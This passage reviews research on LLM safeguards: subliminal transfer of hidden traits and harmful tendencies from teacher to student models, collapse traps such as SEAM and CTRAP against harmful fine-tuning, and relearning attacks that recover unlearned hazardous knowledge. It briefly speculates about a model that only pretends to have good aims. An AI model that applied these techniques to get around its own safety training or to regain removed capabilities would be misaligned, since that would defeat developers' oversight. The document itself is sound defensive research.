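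The output-matching experiment supports part of this by showing that training a model towards ideal outputs can leave a skill in place. It doesn't rule out methods such as CIR, which select what to change inside the network. However, CIR's tests didn't include retraining the model on the forgotten facts themselves.

### Could a student inherit hidden traits?

A student model can sometimes pick up more from its teacher than its training data appears to contain, which researchers call subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a teacher model instructed to love cats answered unrelated requests, such as continuing a series of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those answers also came to favour cats.

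According to *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), student models can inherit harmful tendencies in the same way, even after a filter has removed every meaningful trace of them from the data. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that paraphrasing the data doesn't reliably prevent this either.

The starting weights seem to matter here too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers haven't observed the effect when teacher and student come from different base models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) partly explains this by showing that the student learns a direction in its hidden states that reproduces the teacher's bias, and that removing this direction suppresses the trait. The teacher's outputs apparently contain model-specific traces that a student with different weights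 can't use in the same way.

Lee sees this as further support for distilling into fresh networks. He suggests that a model that only pretends to have good aims might produce a student that really has them, though he calls his explanation speculative. A fresh student can still learn anything that shows in the teacher's probabilities.

UNDO offers less protection against hidden traits than training a student from scratch, because its student begins as a damaged copy of the teacher. At $\alpha = 0.6$, every weight still contains 40% of the teacher's value. Lee and colleagues tested their models only against relearning, so it is unknown whether this similarity is enough to pass on a hidden trait.

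## Making a model collapse when someone retrains it for harm

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can keep training it until a suppressed skill returns. Several research groups have tried to make this retraining destroy the model. Their models work normally on release and after ordinary fine-tuning, but harmful fine-tuning should make them collapse. Gradient ascent can cause the same collapse by accident before a model is released.

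Most of these methods protect a model's refusals. The developer starts with a chat model that declines harmful requests, and the tests measure whether retraining makes it comply. The knowledge behind the harmful answers can stay in the weights, so even if retraining for harm always made the model collapse, the method would only suppress that knowledge, not remove it.

An attacker needs a model that is both harmful and capable. A collapsed model that answers every question with nonsense is harmless, so a low harmfulness score could mean that the model still refuses harmful requests or that it has collapsed. Researchers also have to measure general ability to tell which happened.

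### Blocking one task in a small model

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, introduced the idea. They wanted a model that gives an attacker no head start on one harmful task but stays useful for others. If the attacker has only $n$ examples of the task, the head start is

$$E_n(\theta) = \max_f M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_f M(f(\theta_r, D_n))$$

Here $D_n$ is the set of examples, $f$ is a way of fine-tuning, $M$ is the score on the harmful task and $\theta_r$ is a set of random weights. Taking the maximum lets the attacker keep the best of several attempts. The aim is to reduce $E_n$ to zero or below, so that the attacker might as well start with an untrained network.

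Their method, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats three steps:

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for $K$ steps.
2. Measure the loss on the harmful task after each step.
3. Update the original model to raise those losses and lower the loss on a wanted task.

The update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \left(\ell_d - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \ell_h^{(k)}\right)$$

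where $\ell_d$ is the loss on the wanted task and $\ell_h^{(k)}$ is the harmful loss after $k$ simulated steps. Plain gradient ascent raises the harmful loss only at the current weights. MLAC also raises it at weights an attacker might reach later.

When a task has only two answers, raising the loss can teach the model to choose the wrong one every time, which reveals the right one. Henderson and colleagues therefore let the simulated attacker rescale the model's outputs before the loss is measured. The attacker can flip the answers back, or set the outputs to zero, which amounts to guessing. The harmful loss then can't rise above $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the loss from giving both answers equal probability, whereas ordinary gradient ascent has no such limit. As a result, training no longer rewards flipping the answers.

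The experiment used BERT-tiny, a very small language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The model had to remain good at identifying a person's profession but become useless for identifying their gender. The researchers replaced all pronouns with "they/their" because otherwise even an untrained network could learn to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from ten examples, so the pretrained model would have had almost no head start to remove.

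After MLAC training, a model fine-tuned to identify gender did about as well as a network with random weights, however many examples it was given. The test searched through 50 combinations of fine-tuning settings and repeated the whole search six times. An older method that removes information about gender without simulating any fine-tuning had no visible effect. Simulating 16 steps of fine-tuning during MLAC training was enough for near-random results, even though the test fine-tuning ran for up to 1,000 steps. The blocked model could still learn to identify professions from a few examples, although MLAC had already trained it on that task.

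In this experiment, the "self-destructing" model lost its advantage on one task but did not collapse. The researchers had chosen that task in advance and had data for it. They studied only attackers with few examples. With plenty of data, even an untrained network can learn the task, and a pretrained model mainly saves compute. The researchers left that case for later work. They expected attackers to learn to overcome some of these defences and warned against overconfidence.

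### SEAM: setting harmful and ordinary training against each other

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, tried to cause an actual collapse. Their method, SEAM, uses interference between harmful and ordinary training. A gradient step on harmful answers, with learning rate $\eta$, changes the loss on ordinary answers by about $-\eta \, g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{ord}}$, where $g_{\text{harm}}$ and $g_{\text{ord}}$ are the gradients of the loss on harmful and ordinary answers.

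Suppose $g_{\text{harm}} = (1, 0)$ and $g_{\text{ord}} = (-0.6, 0.8)$. Their dot product is −0.6, so a harmful step of size $\eta$ raises the ordinary loss by about $0.6\eta$. If $g_{\text{ord}}$ were $(0, 1)$ instead, the step would leave the ordinary loss roughly unchanged. SEAM tries to make the two gradients oppose each other by minimising their cosine similarity:

$$L_{\text{sd}} = \frac{g_{\text{harm}} \cdot g_{\text{ord}}}{\|g_{\text{harm}}\|\,\|g_{\text{ord}}\|}$$

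This is −0.6 in the example and reaches its minimum of −1 when the gradients point in opposite directions.

The cosine depends only on the angle between the gradients. If $g_{\text{ord}}$ were a tenth as long, the cosine would still be −0.6, but the harmful step would raise the ordinary loss by only $0.06\eta$. A model that already does well on ordinary text may have a small average gradient on that text, so one harmful step might do little damage.

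Wang and colleagues also expected a short round of harmful fine-tuning to do too little damage, so they made harmful answers harder to relearn. The attacker then needs more steps, and each step should damage the model further. The full loss has three parts:

$$L = L_{\text{ul}} + \alpha L_{\text{up}} + \beta L_{\text{sd}}$$

The unlearning term $L_{\text{ul}}$ raises the loss $\ell$ on harmful answers. It uses $-\log \ell$ instead of $-\ell$, so its gradient is $-\nabla \ell / \ell$, and the updates get weaker as the loss grows. The term $L_{\text{up}}$ trains the model to refuse the same harmful prompts, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ balance the loss terms.

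Minimising the cosine directly would require Hessians, which are far too large to compute for a language model. SEAM instead measures how each gradient changes when the weights move a small distance $\epsilon$ in a direction $\delta$:

$$H\delta \approx \frac{g(\theta + \epsilon\delta) - g(\theta)}{\epsilon}$$

A large $\epsilon$ makes this estimate inaccurate, and a very small one causes rounding problems. The researchers used 0.001. At 0.000001, or at 0.01 and above, either the model became less useful before any attack or the trap became much weaker.

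They then fine-tuned the defended model and an ordinary Llama-2-7B chat model on 1,000 harmful examples at five learning rates. A classifier scored how harmful the answers were. The general score is the average of four benchmarks of knowledge and common sense. The results after retraining are averages over 20 runs:

| Learning rate | Harmfulness, ordinary model | General score, ordinary model | Harmfulness, SEAM | General score, SEAM |
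|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 5.0% | 51.6% | 5.0% | 50.8% |
| 0.00002 | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 0.00005 | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 0.00008 | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 0.0001 | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 0.0002 | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

At the lowest learning rate, the SEAM model kept most of its general ability and still gave few harmful answers, so the trap explains little of its resistance at that rate. General ability fell close to the level of guessing only at the two highest rates. When the researchers left out $L_{\text{sd}}$, retraining barely changed the general score, which is good evidence that the opposing gradients cause the collapse. Leaving out $L_{\text{ul}}$ made the collapse milder. Without $L_{\text{up}}$, the model was close to guessing even before retraining.

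Wang and colleagues counted a model as compromised if its harmfulness score was above 10% and its general score above 30%. None of the attacks in their main comparison produced a compromised model, although the attacks varied in optimiser, learning rate and number of harmful examples (up to 10,000).

In another of the paper's tests, SEAM gave only partial protection against harms it hadn't been trained on. The researchers trained SEAM on seven of 14 categories of harm and then retrained the model on the other seven. At the lowest learning rate, it reached a harmfulness score of 11.7% with a general score of 49.7%. The undefended model's harmfulness score reached 27.1%, so SEAM still helped, but a cautious attacker targeting a category the developer hadn't covered would have got a working, somewhat harmful model. At higher learning rates, the harmfulness score fell to 1.5% or less and the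 general score declined.

Another test mixed harmful examples into ordinary training data. When a fifth of the data was harmful, the undefended model's harmfulness score rose to 76.6%, while the score of the model protected by SEAM was 9.5%. The protected model's general score was 50.8%, almost the same as before. SEAM prevented the harmful retraining without breaking the model, presumably because the ordinary data repaired any damage.

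### CTRAP: training for collapse after one harmful step

CTRAP, short for "collapse trap", specifies how a model should behave once it has collapsed. Yi, Huang and colleagues (*CTRAP*, 2025) designed it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers. They argue that removing selected knowledge can't stop harmful fine-tuning, because a capable model can use its general abilities to relearn the harmful task. In their tests, two unlearning methods made Llama-2-7B less harmful early in retraining, but after about 400 steps the models were nearly as harmful as an undefended one.

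They therefore wanted harmful retraining to make the model "unlearn everything". They define collapse as producing the same token $e$, the word "error", whatever the input:

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) = \text{average over ordinary text of } -\log p_\theta(e \mid \text{preceding text})$$

A model that always predicts "error" has a collapse loss near zero. CTRAP trains the released model to behave well while keeping this loss low at the weights it would have after one harmful step:

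$$\min_\theta \; \ell_{\text{align}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \ell_{\text{collapse}}\big(\theta - \alpha\, g_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\ell_{\text{align}}$ covers both refusals and helpful answers, $g_{\text{harm}}$ is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, $\alpha$ is the size of the simulated step, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the trap. For a small step,

$$\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta - \alpha\, g_{\text{harm}}) \approx \ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta) - \alpha\, g_{\text{harm}} \cdot \nabla \ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta)$$

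The released model has to produce normal text, so $\ell_{\text{collapse}}(\theta)$ must stay high. CTRAP can still lower the total by making the dot product large and positive, so that a step towards harmful answers is also a step towards saying "error". This is similar to SEAM, except that CTRAP makes harmful training resemble training for collapse instead of making it oppose ordinary training.

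The main tests fine-tuned Gemma2-9B on 100 to 500 harmful examples, with 20 passes through them. A moderation model then judged the answers to 1,000 harmful prompts. The table shows the percentage it flagged as harmful:

| Harmful examples | No special defence | NPO | CTRAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| 200 | 22.6% | 13.9% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 43.8% | 33.9% | 2.5% |
| 400 | 58.2% | 50.1% | 7.2% |
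| 500 | 65.5% | 61.0% | 11.3% |

CTRAP did far better than NPO here, and it also did better on average on two other models. With purely harmful data, the average share of harmful answers fell from 34.2% to 10.4% on Llama2-7B and from 22.4% to 1.5% on Qwen2-7B. But on Gemma, harmfulness was already rising at 400 and 500 examples, so these tests don't show where it would have stopped.

There is also less evidence of collapse than for SEAM. The main results cover harmfulness after harmful retraining, but not general benchmarks. Yi and colleagues show one answer that consists of a few normal words followed by "error" repeated many times. They report that the collapse loss rises during harmful retraining and treat this as a sign that the trap is working. But by their own definition, the collapse loss should fall as a model increasingly outputs "error", so it's unclear what this measurement shows.

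CTRAP is sensitive to the size of its simulated step, $\alpha$. In one test with 100 harmful examples, the share of harmful answers was 2.2% with $\alpha = 0.1$, 12.2% with $\alpha = 0.01$ and 10.5% with $\alpha = 1$. A developer would have to choose this value before release, without knowing how an attacker will train the model. CTRAP also took 2.8 times as long as ordinary safety training, though the developer only has to run it once.

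### SDD: answering harmful questions with unrelated text

In Self-Degraded Defense (SDD), Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to answer harmful questions with fluent but irrelevant text, such as instructions for making coffee. They paired about 8,000 harmful questions with answers from ordinary training data, replacing any answer too close in meaning to the question. The method needs no simulated attack or special gradient calculation.

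Chen and colleagues reason that harmful fine-tuning makes a model's previous answers less likely. If those answers were refusals, the model just loses its refusals, but if they were good ordinary prose, the model should get worse at writing good prose in general. Chen and colleagues proved that harmful fine-tuning can reduce general accuracy under some conditions in a simplified model, but not that SDD creates those conditions in a language model.

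After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, a Llama-2-7B chat model gave answers with the highest harm rating to 80% of the test prompts. With SDD, none of its answers received that rating, though some may still have been harmful because the measure ignores lower ratings. SDD was less effective on the version of Llama-2-7B without chat training, where it reduced the share of answers with the highest rating from 43.3% to 18.1%.

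The chat model's MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 29.3% after harmful fine-tuning. The comparison omits an undefended model's score after the same fine-tuning, so it doesn't show how much of the drop SDD caused. SDD also makes the released model answer harmful questions with unrelated essays. Chen and colleagues offer a version that refuses before giving the irrelevant answer.

*Token Buncher* (2025) applies the idea to reinforcement learning. It describes a defence that makes a model's capabilities collapse when someone uses this kind of training to make the model harmful.

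### What happened when the retraining continued

*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) examines whether defences against harmful fine-tuning survive when the attacker trains for longer. It reviews 15 defences and sorts them by intended effect. Twelve are meant to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. These include MLAC, which the paper doesn't count as truly self-destructive. The other three, SEAM, CTRAP and SDD, let the harmful training proceed but are meant to make it ruin the model.

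They also found that the 15 defences use four basic kinds of loss. Each adds something to ordinary safety training, which keeps the model safe and useful at release:

| Kind of loss | What the developer trains for | What it assumes about the attacker | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable region | Good behaviour when the weights or activations shift slightly | The shift stays small | Vaccine, VAA |
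| Information removal | Meaningless internal states for harmful text | The attacker needs the states that exist at release | RepNoise |
| Look-ahead | A chosen result after a simulated attack | The real attack resembles the short simulated one | MLAC, TAR, CTRAP |
| Coupling | Harmful progress that damages ordinary skills | The two stay linked during retraining | SEAM, SDD |

CTRAP and TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance) use look-ahead losses with opposite aims. TAR, which Wang and colleagues describe as an improved version of MLAC for language models, is designed to keep the model refusing after the simulated attack, while CTRAP is designed to make it output "error".

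Zloczower and colleagues tested CTRAP, SDD and four defences of the other type on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, once at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. At 21 points in each run, they measured harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 1 and capability as the average accuracy on four sets of ordinary questions. They also retrained the undefended models in the same way.

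All 72 models were more harmful at the end than at release. The increase averaged 0.372 but was as small as 0.022. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defences made almost no difference to how harmful the model became after three passes. The six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one reached 0.528.

The CTRAP experiment on Zephyr-7B at the highest learning rate tested directly whether harmful retraining would make the model collapse. Harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while capability fell only from 0.574 to 0.501, far from functional collapse. This test was much harder than those in the CTRAP paper, with 18 times as many different harmful examples as the largest of them and a learning rate ten times as high.

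The main exception was VAA on Zephyr. VAA trains refusals under small changes to the weights and concentrates on the examples the model handles worst. Harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, whatever the learning rate. But the defended model started with a capability of only 0.425, compared with 0.664 for ordinary Zephyr, so the defense had already made the model much less useful before release.

VAA also produced a result closer to collapse than CTRAP's, although it isn't designed to cause collapse, so a method's intended effect is evidently a poor guide to how a model will fail. On Qwen3-8B at the highest learning rate, capability fell from 0.455 to 0.255, while harmfulness peaked at 0.363 and then dropped to 0.241.

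The study used only one random seed per run, one harmful dataset and one form of training, whereas *TamperBench* (2026) covers several kinds of tampering. The capability test had only 600 questions, which the researchers had also used to choose settings for four of the six defences. VAA might still fail on Zephyr if training continued beyond three passes.

They classified SEAM but didn't run it. SEAM's own tests used up to 10,000 harmful examples and showed a much deeper collapse than CTRAP did here. The 72 runs give good reason to doubt SEAM's durability but don't show that it fails in the same way.

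Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring harmfulness and capability throughout a long attack, with an undefended model for comparison. Developers rarely publish results even from simpler tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models include no tampering tests. It identifies only one leading model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, with published results from harmful fine-tuning done before release.

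### Why the link can break after release

SEAM's training makes the harmful and ordinary gradients oppose each other at the weights the developer releases. Retraining moves the model to new weights, where both gradients are different. After $T$ steps, the total change in the ordinary loss is roughly

$$\Delta L_{\text{ord}} \approx -\eta \sum_{k=0}^{T-1} g_{\text{harm}}(\theta_k) \cdot g_{\text{ord}}(\theta_k)$$

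SEAM directly controls the angle only at $\theta_0$, the released weights. It may also affect the angle at nearby weights, because gradients usually change gradually, but the loss does not constrain the angle hundreds of steps later.

Suppose the harmful gradient stays at $(1, 0)$ but the opposing part of the ordinary gradient shrinks steadily from 0.6 to zero as the weights move a total distance of 1. Over that distance, the ordinary loss rises by 0.3, the average of 0.6 and zero. After that, harmful training does no more damage. If the gradients later point in similar directions, harmful training could restore some of the lost ability. The trap therefore works only if the model loses its ordinary abilities before the two gradients stop opposing each other.

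CTRAP simulates only one step of an attacker's training, so its objective applies to the weights after that step but not to those after thousands more. A developer could use more compute to simulate a longer attack. Henderson and colleagues protected a tiny model during up to 1,000 real training steps by simulating 16. But the attacker decides how long to train after the developer has already fixed the length of the simulation and released the model.

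The link between harmful retraining and collapse exists only as a pattern in the model's weights. No separate program checks what someone is training the model on, and the attacker controls the data, the loss and the size of each training step.

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) say in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* that no existing method of resisting retraining has theoretical guarantees. Henderson and colleagues had hoped to place a model where harmful training would get stuck in a poor local minimum. But Rosati and colleagues point out that such minima are rare in deep networks and hard to find, and that some training methods can escape them.

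They also proved that an attacker who knows enough can defeat a broad class of defences that work by slowing retraining. The attacker restores fast training by making the model larger, and the added size grows only linearly. This result doesn't settle whether collapse traps can work, because a trap can allow fast harmful training as long as the model breaks. But nobody has proved that a trap will hold against an attacker who is trying to avoid it.

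Even if a trap held, it would protect only against the retraining that triggers it. In a separate test of SEAM and TAR, *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that the safeguards mainly protected refusals and left harmful knowledge in the models, where an attacker could still reach it.

### The cost to legitimate users

A trap that breaks the model during harmless fine-tuning would make an open-weight model much less useful. SEAM and CTRAP both passed basic tests of this. The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning on three ordinary tasks. The SEAM figures are for Llama-2-7B, and the CTRAP figures are averages over three models:

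| Model | Sentiment of film reviews | News topics | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model in the SEAM tests | 94.0% | 90.0% | 18.8% |
| SEAM | 94.4% | 89.7% | 17.3% |
| Ordinary model in the CTRAP tests | 93.0% | 85.6% | 40.7% |
| CTRAP | 93.7% | 84.9% | 40.7% |

These tasks are easy cases because they look nothing like harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned SEAM on 2,000 sensitive but harmless questions. The model didn't break, and its general score rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. The share of safe questions it wrongly refused fell from 16% to 8%. These results are encouraging for people who work on sensitive subjects. The mixed-data test also suggests that a few harmful examples in a large dataset wouldn't accidentally ruin a SEAM model.

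The riskier cases are legitimate projects that need a lot of harmful text. A team building a content filter may have to train on thousands of threats or scams. Training a model to label such text produces different gradients from training it to write it, so it might not set off the trap, but these tests don't cover that case. A safety team that deliberately trains a harmful model to study it would almost certainly set off a working trap, because the trap works the same way whatever the purpose of the training.

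These safeguards may make a model less capable even for some users who never fine-tune it. Zloczower and colleagues measured Zephyr's capability at 0.664 in its ordinary form and 0.574 with CTRAP. Kuo and colleagues found that safeguards generally made models worse at following ordinary instructions. In SEAM's own tests, the loss was less than one point on general benchmarks, so the loss seems to vary with the method, the model and how researchers measure it.

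Setting off the trap can also hurt legitimate users more than attackers. An attacker who breaks one copy of an open-weight model still has the original file and can try again. A legitimate user who sets off the trap by mistake could lose an expensive training run and may not know why the model failed. A developer could reduce this risk by disclosing the trap and listing the kinds of data likely to trigger it, but this would also help attackers.

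The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) says technical safeguards for open-weight models are still immature. Collapse traps currently seem better suited to companies that fine-tune models for their customers, the setting for which Yi and colleagues designed CTRAP. Such a company controls the length and settings of the training, can test the result before anyone uses it, and never hands over the weights. If a trap ruins a legitimate customer's model, the company can restore the original and investigate. Rosati and colleagues draw a similar distinction between accidental misuse, where a defence is useful even if it only makes harmful training harder, and attacks by people determined to get around the defence.

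## Whether removed capabilities return after brief retraining

When an unlearned model's score rises after brief retraining, the retraining may have uncovered knowledge that was still in the weights, or it may have taught the model the same material again. Researchers could tell which happened by comparing it with a model pretrained on filtered data, but few can afford to repeat the pretraining. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a relearning test that doesn't require such a model.

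### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

They begin with a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization began in 1948 or 1949. Unlearning has removed this fact from the weights if

$$I(U(\theta), Y) = 0$$

$\theta$ is the trained weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ is the answer. $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one quantity from another. When it is zero, the unlearned weights would be the same if the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, apart from randomness in training.

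Nobody can compute this for a language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it by retraining the model on most of the unlearned facts and testing it on the rest. Sondej and Yang later used the same test for CIR. None of the facts can be inferred from the others, so the retraining can't teach the model the test answers. If accuracy on the test facts returns to its level before unlearning, the model must still have stored most of them.

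The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and four collections of facts. Three covered knowledge from pretraining: the years of 20th-century events, questions from MMLU, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The fourth was random birthdays for invented people, which the researchers taught the model by fine-tuning. They retrained the model on 628 questions from each collection and tested it on another 157. Unlearning used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method couldn't pass by blocking only one format.

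Deeb and Roger tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They chose settings at which accuracy on retained knowledge fell by no more than 5% of its original value. Then they calculated

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This somewhat overstates how much knowledge returned, because a model can get a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. For example, if the original model scored 64%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 56%. Subtracting 25 points from both scores lowers the ratio to about 80%, which is still most of the knowledge.

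Retraining brought back many of the historical dates even when the researchers made unlearning with RMU so aggressive that accuracy on knowledge the model was meant to keep fell to 25%.

RMU again had a high recovery rate on the birthdays, but the rates for gradient difference and training on wrong answers were lower, at under 35%. These lower rates could mean that almost nothing came back, because a model that had never seen the birthdays scored at most 31.2% when Deeb and Roger retrained it. If the original model knew nearly all of the birthdays, complete removal would also have given a recovery rate of roughly 31%.

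Facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may therefore be much easier to remove than facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes the model more superficially, though they tested only one set of fine-tuned facts. If they are right, tests on TOFU, which also uses fine-tuned facts, will tend to make unlearning methods look more robust than they would be on hazardous biology.

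### What the test can miss

An unlearning method might hide each fact separately, so that uncovering some wouldn't uncover the rest. To test a hard case, Deeb and Roger built a model that they knew still contained the facts after unlearning. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. Then they froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birthdays. The model had to keep other birthdays, so it couldn't block the whole subject.

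Accuracy fell to 35% on the unlearned birthdays and stayed at 82% on the others. Retraining on some of the unlearned birthdays quickly raised accuracy on the other unlearned ones to 83%. The test therefore worked even when the model had to hide particular birthdays and keep similar ones, although the setup was artificial.

The test could still miss suppressed facts if a method hid each one in a different part of the network. A high recovery rate is therefore much better evidence that facts were suppressed than a low rate is that they were removed. The test also needs independent facts, so it isn't suitable for a skill such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with others.

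CIR did well in tests of this design and may well remove more than older methods do. But good results on these tests are hardest to interpret for methods like CIR, which make fact-specific changes. If those changes only hide facts one at a time, retraining on other facts might not reveal the hidden ones.

### Recovery from harmless text

Evaluators can also retrain a model on text that doesn't contain the unwanted knowledge. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) did this in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* with small amounts of loosely related public text. An unlearned model produced harmful information about bioweapons after training on medical articles. A model that had unlearned the Harry Potter books reproduced passages word for word after training on general encyclopedia-style information about the series.

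The Harry Potter result is especially clear evidence that the knowledge was still in the model, since nobody could reconstruct exact passages of a novel from a general description of it. The biology result is weaker evidence, because a model might learn some biology from medical articles during retraining. Hu and colleagues conclude that the unlearning methods they tested only suppress a model's output.

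Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, used even less text. They took versions of Zephyr-7B that had unlearned hazardous knowledge and fine-tuned them on ten examples from the retain set. For comparison, they included a model trained with DPO to refuse hazardous questions, which is ordinary safety training. They scored whichever answer option the model found most probable, so refusing to answer couldn't hide what it knew. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP's biology questions:

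| Method | Before retraining | After ten examples | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 92% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 66% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 80% |

MMLU scores fell by less than two points during this retraining. With 1,000 examples from the retain set, all three models fully recovered their hazardous knowledge.

Retraining on ten harmless examples can't teach a model the answers to more than a thousand questions about hazardous biology, so nearly all the knowledge RMU seemed to remove must still have been in the weights. Łucki and colleagues call the examples unrelated, but some may have covered general biology, which a retain set can include. That makes little difference to the conclusion, because the examples still didn't contain the answers.

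By this measure, RMU was easier to reverse than ordinary refusal training. NPO was harder to reverse than either, but it had lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU had lowered it only to 57.1%.

### Why harmless text can bring knowledge back

Retraining on harmless text may restore forgotten knowledge because the two share a topic. BLUR, a 2025 benchmark, seemed to confirm this. It sorted retraining texts by how closely they related to the forgotten material and found that closer texts restored more of it.

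Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found that BLUR's sets of text differed in size. Models went through each set once, so larger sets gave them more training steps. When Yoon and colleagues trained for the same number of steps on every set and recorded the best score reached during training, related text lost most of its advantage. In the Harry Potter test, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much as text about Harry Potter did.

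They suspected that the form of the sentences mattered more than the topic. To test this, they made a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters forget ten of TOFU's invented authors, then checked whether it could still give their full names. They compared two sets of retraining questions:

- **Same topic.** Questions about the forgotten authors that didn't ask for their names, such as where an author was born.
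- **Same form.** Questions asking for the full names of other authors, in almost the same words as the test questions.

They measured how alike two sentences $s_1$ and $s_2$ were by counting the single-character changes $d$ needed to turn one into the other:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

where $|s|$ is the length of a sentence. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the same-form set and 0.23 for the same-topic set.

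After all three unlearning methods, retraining on questions of the same form restored more names than retraining on questions about the same topic. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, same-form questions restored some names within a few steps, while same-topic questions restored none however long the retraining continued. This is surprising because the same-topic answers could contain the missing name. For example, one states that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

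To explain this, Yoon and colleagues divided each answer into a template, such as "The full name of the author is", and the keywords, here the name itself. They compared the average loss on each part:

$$\text{loss ratio} = \frac{L_{\text{template}}}{L_{\text{keyword}}}$$

This ratio rose steadily during unlearning. The template appears in many answers, so every example trains the model against it, while each name appears in only a few. The model therefore forgets how to begin the answer more thoroughly than it forgets the name. Retraining on other authors' names restores the beginning, and the model can then produce the forgotten name.

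This resembles the shared drift in Palit and colleagues' experiments, and it fits the explanation that Zhang, Qian and colleagues gave for collapse.

If a repeated template causes the problem, varying the wording should help. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the questions in many forms before unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near one. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on the same-form questions no longer restored any names. The model also forgot sooner and lost less general knowledge. Its average score on the retained authors was 0.31, compared with 0.16 without the rewriting.

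The improvement is large, but the main test retrained the model on questions in the original wording, which the rewritten forget set no longer resembled. Retraining on similarly varied questions would be a harder test. TOFU also suits this explanation unusually well, because its answers follow rigid patterns and the model learned them through fine-tuning. Hazardous biology appears in papers, textbooks and web pages with no common template. The character-based measure is also a poor guide to grammar in such text. In the Harry Potter test, it gave similar scores to filler (0.18) and descriptions of the character (0.19).

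### Resistance that comes from collapse

A model that regains little during retraining may have lost the knowledge for good, may never have lost it, or may be too damaged to show it. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (Ataee and Triantafillou, 2026) offers a way to distinguish some of these cases.

TRIAGE measures how unlearning changes a model's sensitivity to different kinds of text. For each weight $i$, it averages the squared gradient of the loss over a collection of text $C$:

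$$F_i(C;\theta) = \text{average over } x \in C \text{ of } \left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

A high value means that changing this weight slightly would have a large effect on the loss for that text. TRIAGE compares these values in the original weights $\theta$ and the unlearned weights $\theta'$:

$$\text{shift}(C) = \frac{\|F(C;\theta) - F(C;\theta')\|}{\|F(C;\theta)\|} \times 100\%$$

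It calculates the shift for material that should be forgotten, closely related material that should be kept, and general text. A precise method should cause a large shift only on the material that should be forgotten. A large shift on general text is a sign of widespread damage.

Ataee and Triantafillou applied 12 unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, using WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, and ran a relearning test on 11 of the resulting models. Every model received the same modest amount of retraining. The last column shows how many percentage points of accuracy on the hazardous questions came back:

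| Methods | Shift on hazardous text | Shift on general text | Accuracy regained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | Under 0.1% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 points |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 points |
| Gradient ascent, gradient difference, LoKU+FILA | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 points |

RMU regained 27 points and Adaptive-RMU, a later version, regained 30. A developer who looked only at the last column would think these two were the worst methods and gradient ascent one of the best.

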